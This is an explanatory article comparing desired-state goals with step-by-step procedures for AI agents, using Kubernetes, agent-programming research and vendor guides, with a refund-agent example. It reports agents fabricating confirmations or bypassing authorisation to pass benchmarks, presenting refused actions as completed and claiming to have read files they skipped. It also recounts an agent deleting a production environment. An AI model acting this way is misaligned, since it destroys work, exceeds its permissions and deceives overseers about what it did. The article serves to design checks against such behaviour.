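# Desired-state goals and step-by-step instructions for AI agents

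## End states, step lists and control loops

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, until a task is complete. Whoever directs the agent can describe the result or list the steps. A *desired state* is a description of how things should be, but not how to get there, such as "three copies of the web service are running". A *procedure* is an ordered list of steps to carry out regardless of the state they leave behind, for example "start a copy of the web service, then add it to the list of servers".

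Desired-state goals and step-by-step instructions are both much older than language models. People who run large computer systems write scripts, which are step-by-step procedures, and they also write descriptions of end states for a program to bring about. The best-known programs that work from such descriptions belong to Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines. A small example in the style of Kubernetes introduces most of the vocabulary.

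### One service, three copies

Suppose a company runs a web service as three identical copies, each able to handle 100 requests a second, for a total of 300. Somebody has written the number three in a file. That file is the *declaration*, the record of the desired state that an agent or controller reads. Kubernetes keeps the desired state in a part of the record named `spec` and the current state in another part named `status`. Its documentation calls the whole thing a "record of intent".

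The *observed state* is what the agent or controller last measured, which may already be out of date. If the last count found three copies ten seconds ago and one crashed two seconds ago, the observed state is still three copies, but only two are running. *Drift* is any difference between the declaration and reality, whether accidental or intended. A crash causes drift, and so does a *human change*, which is an edit a person makes directly to the thing an agent manages, without editing the declaration. For example, an engineer might shut a copy down to save money and leave the file unchanged.

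A *controller* is a program that repeatedly acts to bring the observed state to the desired state. Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses the example of a thermostat, where a person sets a temperature and the device turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to it. In each pass of its *reconciliation loop*, a controller observes the current state, compares it with the declaration, and acts on the difference.

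One pass goes like this. A copy crashes, and the service can now handle only 200 requests a second. The controller counts the copies and gets two. It compares two with the declared three. It starts one. On the next pass it counts three, finds no difference and does nothing. (A crude controller that ignored copies still starting up would count two again and start a fourth, but a later pass would find one too many and remove it.)

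The controller acts on the difference between two numbers, regardless of why the copy disappeared. This makes it robust, but it doesn't fix the underlying cause. If a bug caused the crash, the replacement may well crash too, and the controller will replace that one as well.

### The same repair as a script

An engineer could make the repair with a three-step script. The script removes the dead copy from the load balancer's list, starts a new copy, and adds the new copy to the list. The load balancer is the component that spreads requests over the copies. The script works when it starts from the situation its author had in mind.

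Suppose two engineers get the same alert and both run the script. The second run finds nothing to take off the list, starts a fourth copy and adds it, so the company is paying for 400 requests a second. If the script instead stops after the second step, three copies are running but only two receive traffic, so capacity is still 200. Running the script again starts another copy and adds that one to the list. Capacity is back at 300, but four copies are running and one of them receives no traffic.

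In Google's podcast episode *Imperative vs. Declarative Change Workflows with Dominic Hutton & Niccolo' Cascarano*, Hutton describes a familiar failure in which a changed script leaves infrastructure half deployed and nothing working. Cascarano adds that as scripts multiply, each new one has to take account of all the others. For example, one script sets the software version and a colleague's script sets the number of copies, but neither contains the full intended state of the service they both modify.

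A careful author would have the script start a copy only if fewer than three are running. This prevents extra copies when the second engineer runs it, unless both scripts count at the same moment. The script now contains a desired state, and it mainly differs from a control loop in that it doesn't keep repeating the check.

Repeating an operation is only safe if it is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once (f(f(x)) = f(x)). "Set the number of copies to three" is idempotent, but "add a copy" is not. CFEngine, an older tool that keeps computers in a declared configuration, runs every five minutes by default, so "add a copy" would add 288 copies a day.

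Idempotence alone does not get the service to three copies, though. Take the rule "start a copy if none is running". From zero copies it leads to one, from two copies it leads to two, and a second application never changes anything. The rule is perfectly idempotent and never repairs the service. What a controller needs is *convergence*, which Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, expresses with two conditions. Write π for the rule, q for the starting state and q* for the promised state. Then:

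- π(q) = q*, so the rule takes the system to the promised state;
- π(q*) = q*, so once there, the system stays put.

Mathematicians call q* a fixed point. The first condition is the one that "start a copy if none is running" fails.

### Acting on the state instead of the events

An automatic repair system can also react to messages such as "a copy crashed", "add four" or "remove three". Engineers call this design edge-triggered, a term from electronics, where a circuit can respond either to a change in a signal or to its present level. Kubernetes is level-based, so it works toward the latest declaration and disregards earlier versions. In an example from Kubernetes' *API Conventions*, a user changes a value from 2 to 5 and then to 3, and the system need not pass through 5.

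Hacker Noon's *Level Triggering and Reconciliation in Kubernetes* gives an example of how relying on events can go wrong. A user scales a service from one copy to five and then down to two. An event-driven system receives this as "add four" followed by "remove three". Copies take time to start, so if only three are running when the second instruction arrives, removing three leaves none. A level-based controller would compare the three running copies with the desired two and remove one. An event-driven system also has nothing to react to if the report of a crash is lost, whereas a reconciliation loop finds the missing copy at its next count.

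Sending events takes fewer resources than sending the full state, and designers can limit the damage from lost events by adding a periodic full comparison. Events can also include the cause of a change, which a count of copies doesn't include. "The copy crashed" and "an engineer shut the copy down" are different events that produce the same observed state of two copies, which is why controllers sometimes reverse changes that people made on purpose.

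### Goals that end and goals that stay in force

Researchers on software agents drew the same distinction. Around 2000, most languages for programming agents treated a goal as a set of steps. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* contrasts this "goal-to-do" with a "goal-to-be", a description of the state the agent should reach, and proposes a language built on the latter. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues argued that an agent needs both the description and the steps. It needs the description to check whether it has succeeded, whether success has become impossible, or whether two goals conflict. Without the steps, it may adopt goals it has no means of reaching (their example is making it stop raining), or deliberate for too long while the world changes.

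In their example, a hungry cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair, so the cat goes by way of a shelf, finds food there, and eats it. The cat achieves its goal even though its plan failed. If the person had moved the food instead, the cat would have completed its plan but found no food on the table.

Winikoff and colleagues write such a goal as Goal(s, P, f), which means that the agent should achieve condition s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true. If s already holds, the agent does nothing. If s or f becomes true partway through a plan, it abandons the plan. If a plan runs to its end and neither is true, it tries again. This is very nearly a reconciliation loop, except that it ends once s or f is true.

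The exit makes it an *achievement goal*, a goal that ends once its condition has been met. A *maintenance goal* stays in force and is restored whenever its condition fails. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, put the difference in temporal logic, where ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always":

- ◇φ is an achievement goal: at some point, three copies are running.
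- □φ is a strict maintenance goal: three copies are always running. The first crash violates it for good.
- □(¬φ → ◇φ) is a *reactive* maintenance goal: whenever three copies are not running, at some later point they are.

The last formula describes the controller. It contains no deadline, so a repair that takes a month satisfies it as well as one that takes a second, and anyone who needs a time limit has to add it to the formula. Maintenance can also be *proactive*, meaning that the agent tries to prevent the failure. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics (2012)* gives the example of a robot that needs fuel. A reactive robot refuels when its fuel drops below a threshold, while a proactive one avoids getting that low. For the web service, proactive maintenance might mean starting a replacement before the company switches off an old machine.

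Kubernetes uses both main types. A Job runs a task, and its controller marks it finished when the work is done. Keeping three copies of a web service running is never finished in this sense, and according to the documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state.

Achievement goals and maintenance goals are easy to confuse in ordinary English. "Make sure three copies are running" could be either. If an engineer removes a copy tomorrow, an agent with a maintenance goal will restore it within minutes, while an agent with an achievement goal will leave it removed.

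### From CFEngine to Kubernetes

Mark Burgess introduced CFEngine at Oslo University in 1993. He wrote in *Cfengine some facts*, a set of slides from 2010, that the point was to document the desired state of computers "rather than change algorithms". In 1998 he recast the tool as a kind of immune system for computers, and over the next few years he worked out the theory of convergence. Promise theory followed in 2004. Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. Each machine in CFEngine therefore fetches the policy and applies it to itself, and nobody can send it instructions from outside.

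According to the slides, many users ran CFEngine only while installing machines and never for repair, or filled its policies with shell commands, using a desired-state tool to write procedures.

IBM took up a broader version of the idea under the name autonomic computing. In 2003, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess described systems that "manage themselves according to an administrator's goals". IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) describes a manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. This is the reconciliation loop with its middle step split into analysis and planning. Kubernetes, introduced in 2014, made the loop its core operating model.

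### When a language model closes the gap

An AI agent with a desired state follows the same basic loop as a controller. It looks at the situation, compares it with the goal, acts, and looks again. Fussell (2026), in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question*, notes that they differ in the middle of the loop, where the controller runs logic that a developer wrote in advance while the agent relies on a model's judgement, so the two don't offer the same guarantees.

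The controller for the web service can start or stop copies. An agent with command-line access can also read the crash log, fix the bug, double the memory, move the service to another machine or restart the whole cluster. It might end the crashes, which is better than replacing copies forever as the controller would, but it might also do something the engineers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

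The goal itself can also be ambiguous. A declared count of three copies has only one meaning to the controller, but "keep the service healthy" could mean that each copy is running, that it answers requests, or that it answers them quickly. Burgess describes a trade-off between small languages, which can be exact but cannot express much, and large ones, which can express nearly anything but leave room for misunderstanding. CFEngine uses a small language. Prompts to language models use a large one, and Burgess compares them to a vague constraint on what the agent will do. Longer prompts remove some of the ambiguity without making the response predictable. Burgess also holds that convergence to a fixed point is the only plausible safeguard for safety-critical goals. That seems too strong, since a system can converge reliably on a badly described state.

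An agent may also be wrong about whether it has finished. A controller can be wrong too. If it only counts running copies of a program, it will miss a copy that is running but not responding. But it will make that mistake consistently, and an engineer can find the cause in the code. An agent may check its work differently each time, for example by running a test or by rereading the work and concluding that it looks done.

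Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks such checks from top to bottom: a deterministic test, rules, delayed results from real use, a model's opinion, and a human's approval, which he counts as supervision. He then classified fifty published specifications for coding agents that work in loops. In 70 percent the main check was a deterministic test or a fixed rule, and in 22 percent it was a model acting as judge. People chose to publish these designs in a catalogue, so the checks used in everyday practice are probably less strict. Macedo also wants each specification to name the ways it can end (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, out of budget), so that running out of budget never counts as success. The failure condition f in Winikoff and colleagues (2002) served part of the same purpose.

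Macedo also cites the AI company Anthropic's distinction between a *workflow*, in which a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, and an *agent*, in which the model chooses the next step. A workflow can still contain a language model. When a copy crashes, for example, a model might summarise the log, a script might start a replacement, and a model might draft a note to the engineers, always in that order. An agent could instead choose to skip the log, or to ask someone before making any changes.

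| | What a person writes | What determines the next action | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | A procedure | The order of the lines | The last line, or an error |
| Workflow with a model in it | A procedure | The developer's sequence | The last step, or an error |
| Controller | A declaration | Fixed rules applied to the difference | For a maintenance goal, nothing |
| AI agent | Either form | The model | The model's judgement, an outside check or a budget |

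"Either form" in the last row needs a qualification, because written steps constrain an agent less than they constrain a script. An agent given the three-step repair script in plain English still has to decide what counts as the dead copy, how to start a new one, and what to do if the second step fails. It might rerun everything and leave a forgotten copy behind, or it might notice the half-finished repair and complete it.

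## When to give an end state and when to give steps

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds, and a customer writes that their $120 headphones arrived broken. The shop could give the agent a procedure: look up the order, check the delivery date, send $120 to the customer's card, and email a confirmation. Or it could give the agent a desired state, such as "the customer has the refund our policy allows and knows about it".

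The author of the procedure plans the refund before any customer has written in. If a colleague has already sent this customer a partial refund of $40, an agent following the four steps still sends $120, and the shop has paid back $160 on a $120 order. An agent given the desired state plans after looking at the case, so it can see the $40 and send the remaining $80. But the author then has to know what a finished refund looks like, which can be harder than writing down what the staff usually do.

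The choice also affects whether the agent notices a failed step. Suppose the payment system accepts the refund and the bank rejects it an hour later. An agent working through the list has finished step three and moves on to the email. An agent given an end state has a reason to check whether the money arrived, though it may check badly.

Step-by-step instructions are easier to audit than an end state because an auditor can compare the agent's log with the steps and look for any that are missing. With an end state, the auditor can check the result and read how the agent reached it, but has no list of steps to compare the log with.

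Some cases will be ones nobody foresaw, such as a customer who has closed the card. An agent with only steps will probably get an error and stop, which is annoying for the customer but puts the case in front of a person. An agent with an end state will look for another way to pay the customer. It might offer store credit, but it might also send the money to a bank account whose number was typed into the chat, which is what a thief who had broken into the customer's email would ask for.

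### When the path matters

For many tasks, only the end state matters. If an agent gets three copies of a web service running again, it rarely matters which log it read first. The path matters when some of the ways to reach the end state are unacceptable.

Some tasks need steps because the law requires a particular order. A hospital must get a patient's consent before an operation, but a goal of having a signed consent form on file would also be met by a form signed the day after. Order also matters when a step can't be undone. A controller that starts an extra copy of a program can remove it on the next pass, but an agent that deletes a database and then finds that the backup is empty can't undo the deletion.

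Mandatory checks are easy to drop because they rarely change the result. If 995 of every 1,000 people who ask for a refund are who they say they are, an agent that never checks identity will be right 995 times.

Sometimes the shop also needs evidence of the process, for example that a supervisor approved each large refund. The author could put this into the end state ("an approval dated before the payment is on file"), but then the agent can reach that state by writing the approval itself. The record is stronger evidence if it comes from a system that the agent can't write to.

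Agents sometimes reach the correct end state by breaking rules. The benchmark tau-bench gives agents customer-service tasks and scores them by the final state of a database. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) adds a check of how the agent got there, and uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes even though the agent broke the required procedure, for instance by bypassing an authorisation or fabricating a confirmation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that this check found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the benchmark's reported successes.

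*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a higher figure on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one procedural rule. This sounds worse than it is, because the most common violation (449 of 723 instances) was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time, which the rules forbade but which need not affect the customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model. Still, checking only the final database would have missed all of these violations, including the serious ones.

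### OpenAI's move towards outcomes

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from April 2025, recommends steps. Developers should turn their existing operating procedures into routines in which every step corresponds to a specific action or output, with branches for cases such as a customer who leaves out information. It even includes a prompt for having a model rewrite a help-centre article as a numbered list. (The same guide gives refund approval as an example of work that needs judgement and suits an agent better than fixed rules.)

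The advice for GPT-5.5 is nearly the opposite. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to describe the expected outcome, the success criteria and the allowed side effects, and to avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". The guide says that earlier models needed more help to stay on track, but that with GPT-5.5, old instructions about process can add noise and keep the model from finding a better route. It recommends keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and actions that should never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it prefers decision rules.

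OpenAI's example prompt for customer service asks the agent to resolve the issue "end to end" and then defines success. The agent must decide eligibility from the policy and the account data, complete any allowed action before it replies, and list what it did and what blocked it. OpenAI has dropped the list of steps, but alongside the end state it has kept the two constraints on the path that it cared about, which are what the agent bases its decision on and that it acts before replying.

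OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says developers often needn't prescribe every step because the model can infer more of the user's goal, but they should still supply hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. In a sample policy, a request to diagnose a problem doesn't authorise the agent to fix it, but a request to fix it authorises local changes and harmless tests. The agent needs confirmation for purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any material expansion of the task.

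For unsupervised work, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises specifying the outcome and the decisions that need the user's input. The agent should stop only before an irreversible or destructive action, or if the scope changes significantly, it can't proceed, or the user has to decide something. OpenAI's guide for ordinary users also keeps the GPT-5.5 guide's exception, which is to describe a process "when the process itself matters", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

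So the exceptions are now mostly stopping points. These work well for approving a payment. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests that the agent first do all the work it already has permission for, so that the user approves a concrete result as the final step. But an approval at the end comes too late for a check that belongs at the beginning, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an account. One of the sample prompts for GPT-6 also tells the model not to introduce approval flows because of hypothetical risks, so a shop that copies this prompt should name the approval steps it does need.

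### What the 10 to 15 percent measures

According to the GPT-5.6 guide, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of OpenAI's internal runs with coding agents, while total tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) fell by 41 to 66 percent and cost fell by 33 to 67 percent. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to test changes on their own tasks.

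OpenAI didn't test whether end states work better than steps. The lean prompts had fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions, but a prompt shortened this way could still contain a ten-step procedure. The guide also doesn't give the number of runs, the tasks or the starting scores, and "10 to 15 percent" could mean percentage points or a relative gain. If the evaluations graded only the finished code, as coding evaluations usually do, an agent wouldn't have lost points for skipping a mandatory review.

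In-house tests like this one can show that a long prompt has a downside, at least for this model on these tasks, but not which lines a particular company can delete. OpenAI's method is more useful for that than its number. The method is to start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, run the same evaluations again, and repeat. For a refund agent, those evaluations need to test whether the agent made the identity check.

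### An experiment with declarative controls

Agents that operate desktop software offer a more direct comparison. To make every slide in a presentation blue, an agent normally has to click through six controls in the right order, starting with the Design tab. Wang, Li and Chen (2026), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, built an interface that lets the model name only the two controls that matter, "Blue" and "Apply to All", and ordinary code navigates to them. The model can also specify that a scrollbar should be at 80 percent, and the code moves it there, so the model doesn't have to keep dragging it and checking its position.

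The test covered 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with three runs per task and a limit of 30 steps. The baseline was Microsoft's UFO-2 agent, restricted to the graphical interface. Both setups used GPT-5. The baseline succeeded in 36 of 81 runs (44.4 percent), compared with 60 of 81 (74.1 percent) when the declarative interface was added. Successful runs also took fewer model calls, averaging 4.61 instead of 8.16.

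The declarative agent had also received a map of each program's menus, which might have explained the gain. To test this, the researchers gave the baseline agent the same map without the new commands. With GPT-5, it succeeded in 42.0 percent of runs, slightly fewer than without the map. The map helped the smaller GPT-5-mini, raising its success rate from 17.3 to 23.5 percent, but the full interface raised it to 43.2 percent.

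This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the title suggests. The experiment varied how the model passed instructions to the software, while people described their tasks the same way in every condition. The steps were also still there, but in code. Preparing that code took about 1.5 person-days per program, plus up to three hours of automatic exploration, and covered only one version of the program. Declaring a state worked because the code provided a reliable procedure for reaching it. For freehand drawing, where no such procedure exists, the agent had to go back to the mouse. The experiment also included only 27 tasks, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, so the gap may be smaller today.

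In the baseline, 21 of 45 failures came from finding or handling controls. With the declarative interface, 21 runs failed in total, and the most common cause was an ambiguous task description, which accounted for 42.9 percent of them.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

If some steps are mandatory, whoever writes the instructions has to decide how to make sure the agent follows them. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared four ways to do this. Their agents ran simulated procurement projects with steps such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor, some of which had to wait for others. The basic version had ten steps. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and set traps, such as asking for a step too early or mentioning a finished step as if it were still open. A program scored the agents by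 exact matching, and one wrong action failed the whole episode.

All agents had the same rules and conversation. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a mistake, and each figure is based on 128 episodes. The two models are open Qwen models, one large (235B) and one small (35B).

| What the agent got in addition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
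| Nothing | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An exact checklist of what was done, blocked or cancelled | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction for the current turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The same instruction, and software that refused wrong actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always correct but helped surprisingly little. In one episode, the large model wrote that the checklist showed a step as done, then repeated the step. A status list that the model kept itself worked better than the checklist, even with errors (70 percent against 55). Zhang and colleagues suspect that writing the state down constrains a model more than reading it does.

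Part of the last row's advantage depends on the scoring. The main scoring counted a step as done if the model refused it but cited its code. Under a more lenient scoring, the difference between instructions and enforcement was no longer statistically significant for the large model. Reasoning also narrowed the gaps, so a current frontier model may need enforcement less than these models did.

Enforcement also works less well when the software has wrong information. When the researchers corrupted the software's record about twice per episode, success fell from 98 to 41 percent. When another model reworded the user's requests, the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step, and success with enforcement fell from 100 to 78 percent. Enforcement doesn't prevent omissions, because the software can refuse an action but can't make the agent perform one. Refusals can also go unnoticed.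 The small model's replies made 70 of 86 refused actions sound completed, until the researchers had the software report each refusal in the same turn.

The gate was also tested on two existing benchmarks. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, it raised the large model's success from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference for the small model, which rarely attempted the forbidden changes anyway. In PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from free text when it is time to carry out an intended action. Enforcing the software's guess about this lowered the small model's score from 63 percent, with no help, to 55 percent. This suggests that a program can enforce a condition it can look up, such as "no payment without an approval number", but should not enforce one it has to guess at, such as "no payment unless the customer is really upset".

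### The case for written procedures

Compliance isn't the only reason to give steps. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) claims that agents often fail at long tasks despite having the necessary knowledge. A model may know what a deployment pipeline is and still lose track of the order in which things have to happen. The paper proposes writing these dependencies down in a graph, with goals as nodes and prerequisites as links. To deploy a web service, for example, an agent needs passing tests, a finished build and a machine to run it on. The graph is somewhere between a procedure and a desired state, because it doesn't specify commands and leaves the order open where no prerequisite fixes it.

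Leung and colleagues' evidence comes from the video game Minecraft, where a diamond axe requires diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, and so on. A language model built a graph of these requirements from wiki pages and recipe files. With Llama 3.2-Vision, agents that used the graph completed 66.1 percent of the runs in the diamond tier, while every baseline completed none. The difference is large, but Minecraft's crafting rules are fixed and almost completely documented, and Llama 3.2-Vision is a weak model by current standards. Leung and colleagues say that their examples from medicine and manufacturing are only illustrations. They expect graphs to help less with creative work, or when the agent has to discover the structure of the task as it goes.

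They also point out a limit to the auditing argument. An auditor can follow the agent through the graph and see which prerequisite it considered satisfied at each point, but if the agent wrongly considered the tests passed, the trail will not show the error. They propose requiring evidence from the environment, such as the test system's own report, instead of relying on the model's assessment.

The software company 37signals moved its applications off Kubernetes and now manages its servers with tools that run explicit commands. Its post *Leaning imperative*, written by an intern on the operations team, gives two main reasons. First, when a command fails, an engineer can see from the error message what failed and where, which matters when an alert has just woken them at 3 a.m. Second, nothing changes the system without the engineer's knowledge. The post cites an outage at Reddit, where a setting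 still used an outdated name after a Kubernetes upgrade, and engineers had to work out the problem while the system kept trying to change itself.

37signals also likes having somebody resize its machines by hand, because that person then finds out why a machine needs more capacity. This is practical for 37signals because its workloads are predictable and it has spare capacity, but the post contains no measurements. The point about readable failures also applies to AI agents, except that an agent may work around a failed command and leave no error to read. An author who wants to see the error can add "if this step fails, stop and report it".

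### Choosing, and a refund written three ways

| Situation | What to give the agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The result is easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo | An end state | A clumsy route costs little |
| Cases vary more than the author can list | An end state, and when to stop and ask | A list would miss cases |
| The law or a contract fixes an order | An end state plus that order | The final record can look the same either way |
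| One action is irreversible | An end state plus an approval just before that action | Nobody can repair it afterwards |
| A check rarely changes the result | An end state plus the check, with proof from another system | Outcome tests will miss a skipped check |
| A weaker model has to handle many dependencies | An end state plus explicit prerequisites | The model may lose track of them |
| The steps never vary and need no judgement | No agent: a script or a fixed workflow | A model adds cost and variation |
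| Nobody can say yet what "finished" means | Steps for a small first part | The agent would have to guess the goal |

Here is the refund for the broken headphones as steps only:

> 1. Ask for the order number and look up the order.
> 2. Check that delivery was at most 30 days ago.
> 3. Refund the full price to the original card.
> 4. Email the customer a confirmation.

As an end state only:

> The customer has received the full refund the policy allows for this order, counting earlier refunds, and an email stating the amount.

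And as an end state with two mandatory steps:

> The customer has received the full refund the policy allows for this order, counting earlier refunds, and has an email stating the amount. Before opening the order, confirm the customer's identity with a one-time code sent to the phone number on file. Before sending any money, get a supervisor's approval for the exact amount and the destination account. If either step fails, stop and pass the case to a person.

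The first version sends $120 to the customer who already has $40. The author can add a line for earlier refunds, then one for gift cards, then one for orders in two parcels, and the list will keep growing. The second version gets the amount right, but it pays the thief with the stolen email account as readily as the customer, since nothing in it requires the agent to find out who is writing. (It could say "the *rightful* customer", and wording an end state so that it excludes bad routes is a craft of its own, but the agent would still have to decide how much proof is enough.)

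The third version leaves the agent free to deal with the earlier refund and the closed card. The thief can't get past the one-time code unless he also has the phone, and even then the supervisor at least sees an unfamiliar account number. The shop should enforce these two steps in its software as well as in the text. The order system can stay locked until the code has matched, and the payment tool can reject any transfer that lacks an approval number for that amount and account, and immediately notify the agent. The agent then can't skip either step, whether by forgetting it or by deciding it's unnecessary. If the supervisor is away until Monday, the customer has to wait until then.

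## How to write an end state that rules out unwanted routes

An end state specifies only the result, so any route that reaches it counts as success. Suppose the web service with three copies has become unreliable, and someone tells an AI agent to get it back to three healthy copies. The agent could find the fault and repair it. It could also delete the whole installation and build a new one, but the service would be down in the meantime and the files that customers uploaded might be lost. Both routes satisfy the goal, because the goal doesn't include keeping the service running or preserving the files.

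A controller that can only start and stop copies cannot delete the installation, but an agent with a command line can take any route its permissions allow.

### The Kiro incident

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had taken a destructive route at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In mid-December 2025, they said, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, who didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires it. A senior employee called this outage and another involving an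 AI tool "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon publicly disputes the cause, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption, and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". After the December incident, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which are the ones customers use.

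The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The permissions determined which routes Kiro could take, and Kiro chose one of them. Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro chose deletion. But neither the statement nor The Decoder quotes what the engineers asked Kiro to do, so we can't tell from the incident whether a better goal would have prevented the outage.

Amazon has a point about access controls, since an agent without permission to delete an environment can't delete it, however it interprets its goal. The goal's wording still matters because permissions are often coarse. For example, an agent that needs permission to delete temporary files may get one that also lets it delete the customers' files.

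### Seven questions for the author

An author can close many of the unwanted routes by answering seven questions in this order:

1. What will be true at the end, in terms that someone can measure?
2. Which check will prove it?
3. What must not change on the way?
4. What should happen to everything the goal leaves out?
5. Does the goal end once the condition holds, or does it stay in force?
6. How much time or money may the agent use?
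7. In what other ways may the agent stop, and what should it call them?

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice on some of these points for their coding agents. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells Codex users to decide the intended result, what to leave alone, how to check progress and when to stop. Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users specify one measurable end state, how to check it, and any constraints that matter.

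### The condition, the check and the constraints

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how a security company uses Codex to search widely used open-source software for bugs. One of the worst goals its engineers saw was "find bugs in" followed by the name of a project. Codex had no way to tell when it had finished, so it kept running and reported bugs with no real-world impact.

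Too much detail also caused trouble. When the engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar bugs, it found nothing. When they replaced that explanation with one sentence about the kind of bug, it found many. They reported nine, and the project had fixed three by the time the company wrote about it. These are anecdotes from a joint project with OpenAI, not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that a condition should define precisely what counts as a result and leave the agent free to choose where to look.

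The condition should also contain only one outcome. While searching for bugs in zlib, a compression library, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. When the engineers added a requirement that the search reach most of the code, Codex pursued coverage and neglected the bugs. It worked better to have Codex pick the five most promising areas and give each its own session, plus one session free to search anywhere.

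The check should measure the work itself, because an agent's report can be wrong. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they opened every file. Trail of Bits noticed that Codex tended to skip files even when told to read everything, so the company built aicov, a tool that records which lines Codex has read. A program can use that record to check whether Codex has read all the code.

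Constraints state what the agent must leave intact. For the web service, the author might write that customers' files must stay unchanged and that at least two copies of the service must keep answering requests throughout. Checking the files afterwards can confirm the first constraint. Confirming the second requires a record of the whole period, because the service could end with three healthy copies after an hour with none.

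Trail of Bits has Codex check its own draft of the goal for missing constraints. Codex lists the shortcuts a model might take to meet the goal, then revises the wording to exclude them. When the engineers discover another shortcut during a run, they rule it out in the next version. The list is never complete, which is one reason researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general.

### What a missing line means

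Every declaration omits some values, and software may leave an omitted value unchanged, reset it to a default, or delete it. Two well-documented tools handle omissions differently.

Redpanda's *Manage Resources with GitOps* describes a tool that keeps the settings of AI agents and model providers in files and makes the live system match them. The tool treats each file as the complete desired state, so it sets any missing field to the value a newly created resource would have, which is usually empty or zero. If an engineer removes the line `enabled: true` because it looks redundant, the next run switches that resource off.

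Deleting one line from the file can disable a model provider, but deleting the whole file leaves it running, because Redpanda's tool never deletes or changes resources that its files don't mention. A preview command lists the pending changes, and anyone who edits these files should probably run it every time.

According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, users submit a file containing only the fields they want to control, and Kubernetes leaves alone the fields they have never set. It also tracks *field ownership*, meaning which person or program is entitled to set a given value. If a user removes a field from the file, Kubernetes deletes it or resets it to its default, unless another person or program owns it.

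This can surprise a team that wants an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies as demand changes, to set the number of copies. If an engineer removes the line `replicas: 3` before the autoscaler has written a number of its own, Kubernetes falls back to the default of one copy, and the web service's capacity drops from 300 requests a second to 100. The simplest remedy is to remove the line only after the autoscaler has written its value and Kubernetes has reported a conflict.

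| What is missing from the file | Redpanda's tool | Kubernetes' Server-Side Apply |
|---|---|---|
| A field that this author never set | Resets it, usually to empty or zero | Leaves it alone |
| A field that this author used to set | Resets it, usually to empty or zero | Deletes it or resets it to its default, unless somebody else also owns it |

A goal written in ordinary English has no such rule. If the goal for the web service doesn't mention the nightly backup, an agent might keep the backup or switch it off because it slows the machines down. The safest default is usually "Leave everything this goal doesn't mention as it is." This is sometimes too strict, for instance when a repair needs a newer version of a library. "Ask before changing anything else" handles those cases, though the agent will sometimes interrupt its user. If the agent is supposed to delete something, the author should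 name it ("delete the unused servers web-4 and web-5, and no others").

### Endings, budgets and other ways to stop

For an achievement goal, the author can write "this goal ends the first time the check passes". A maintenance goal needs a schedule and preferably an end date, such as "check every night until 31 March". Without an end date, the agent may keep restoring the condition long after people have forgotten its purpose.

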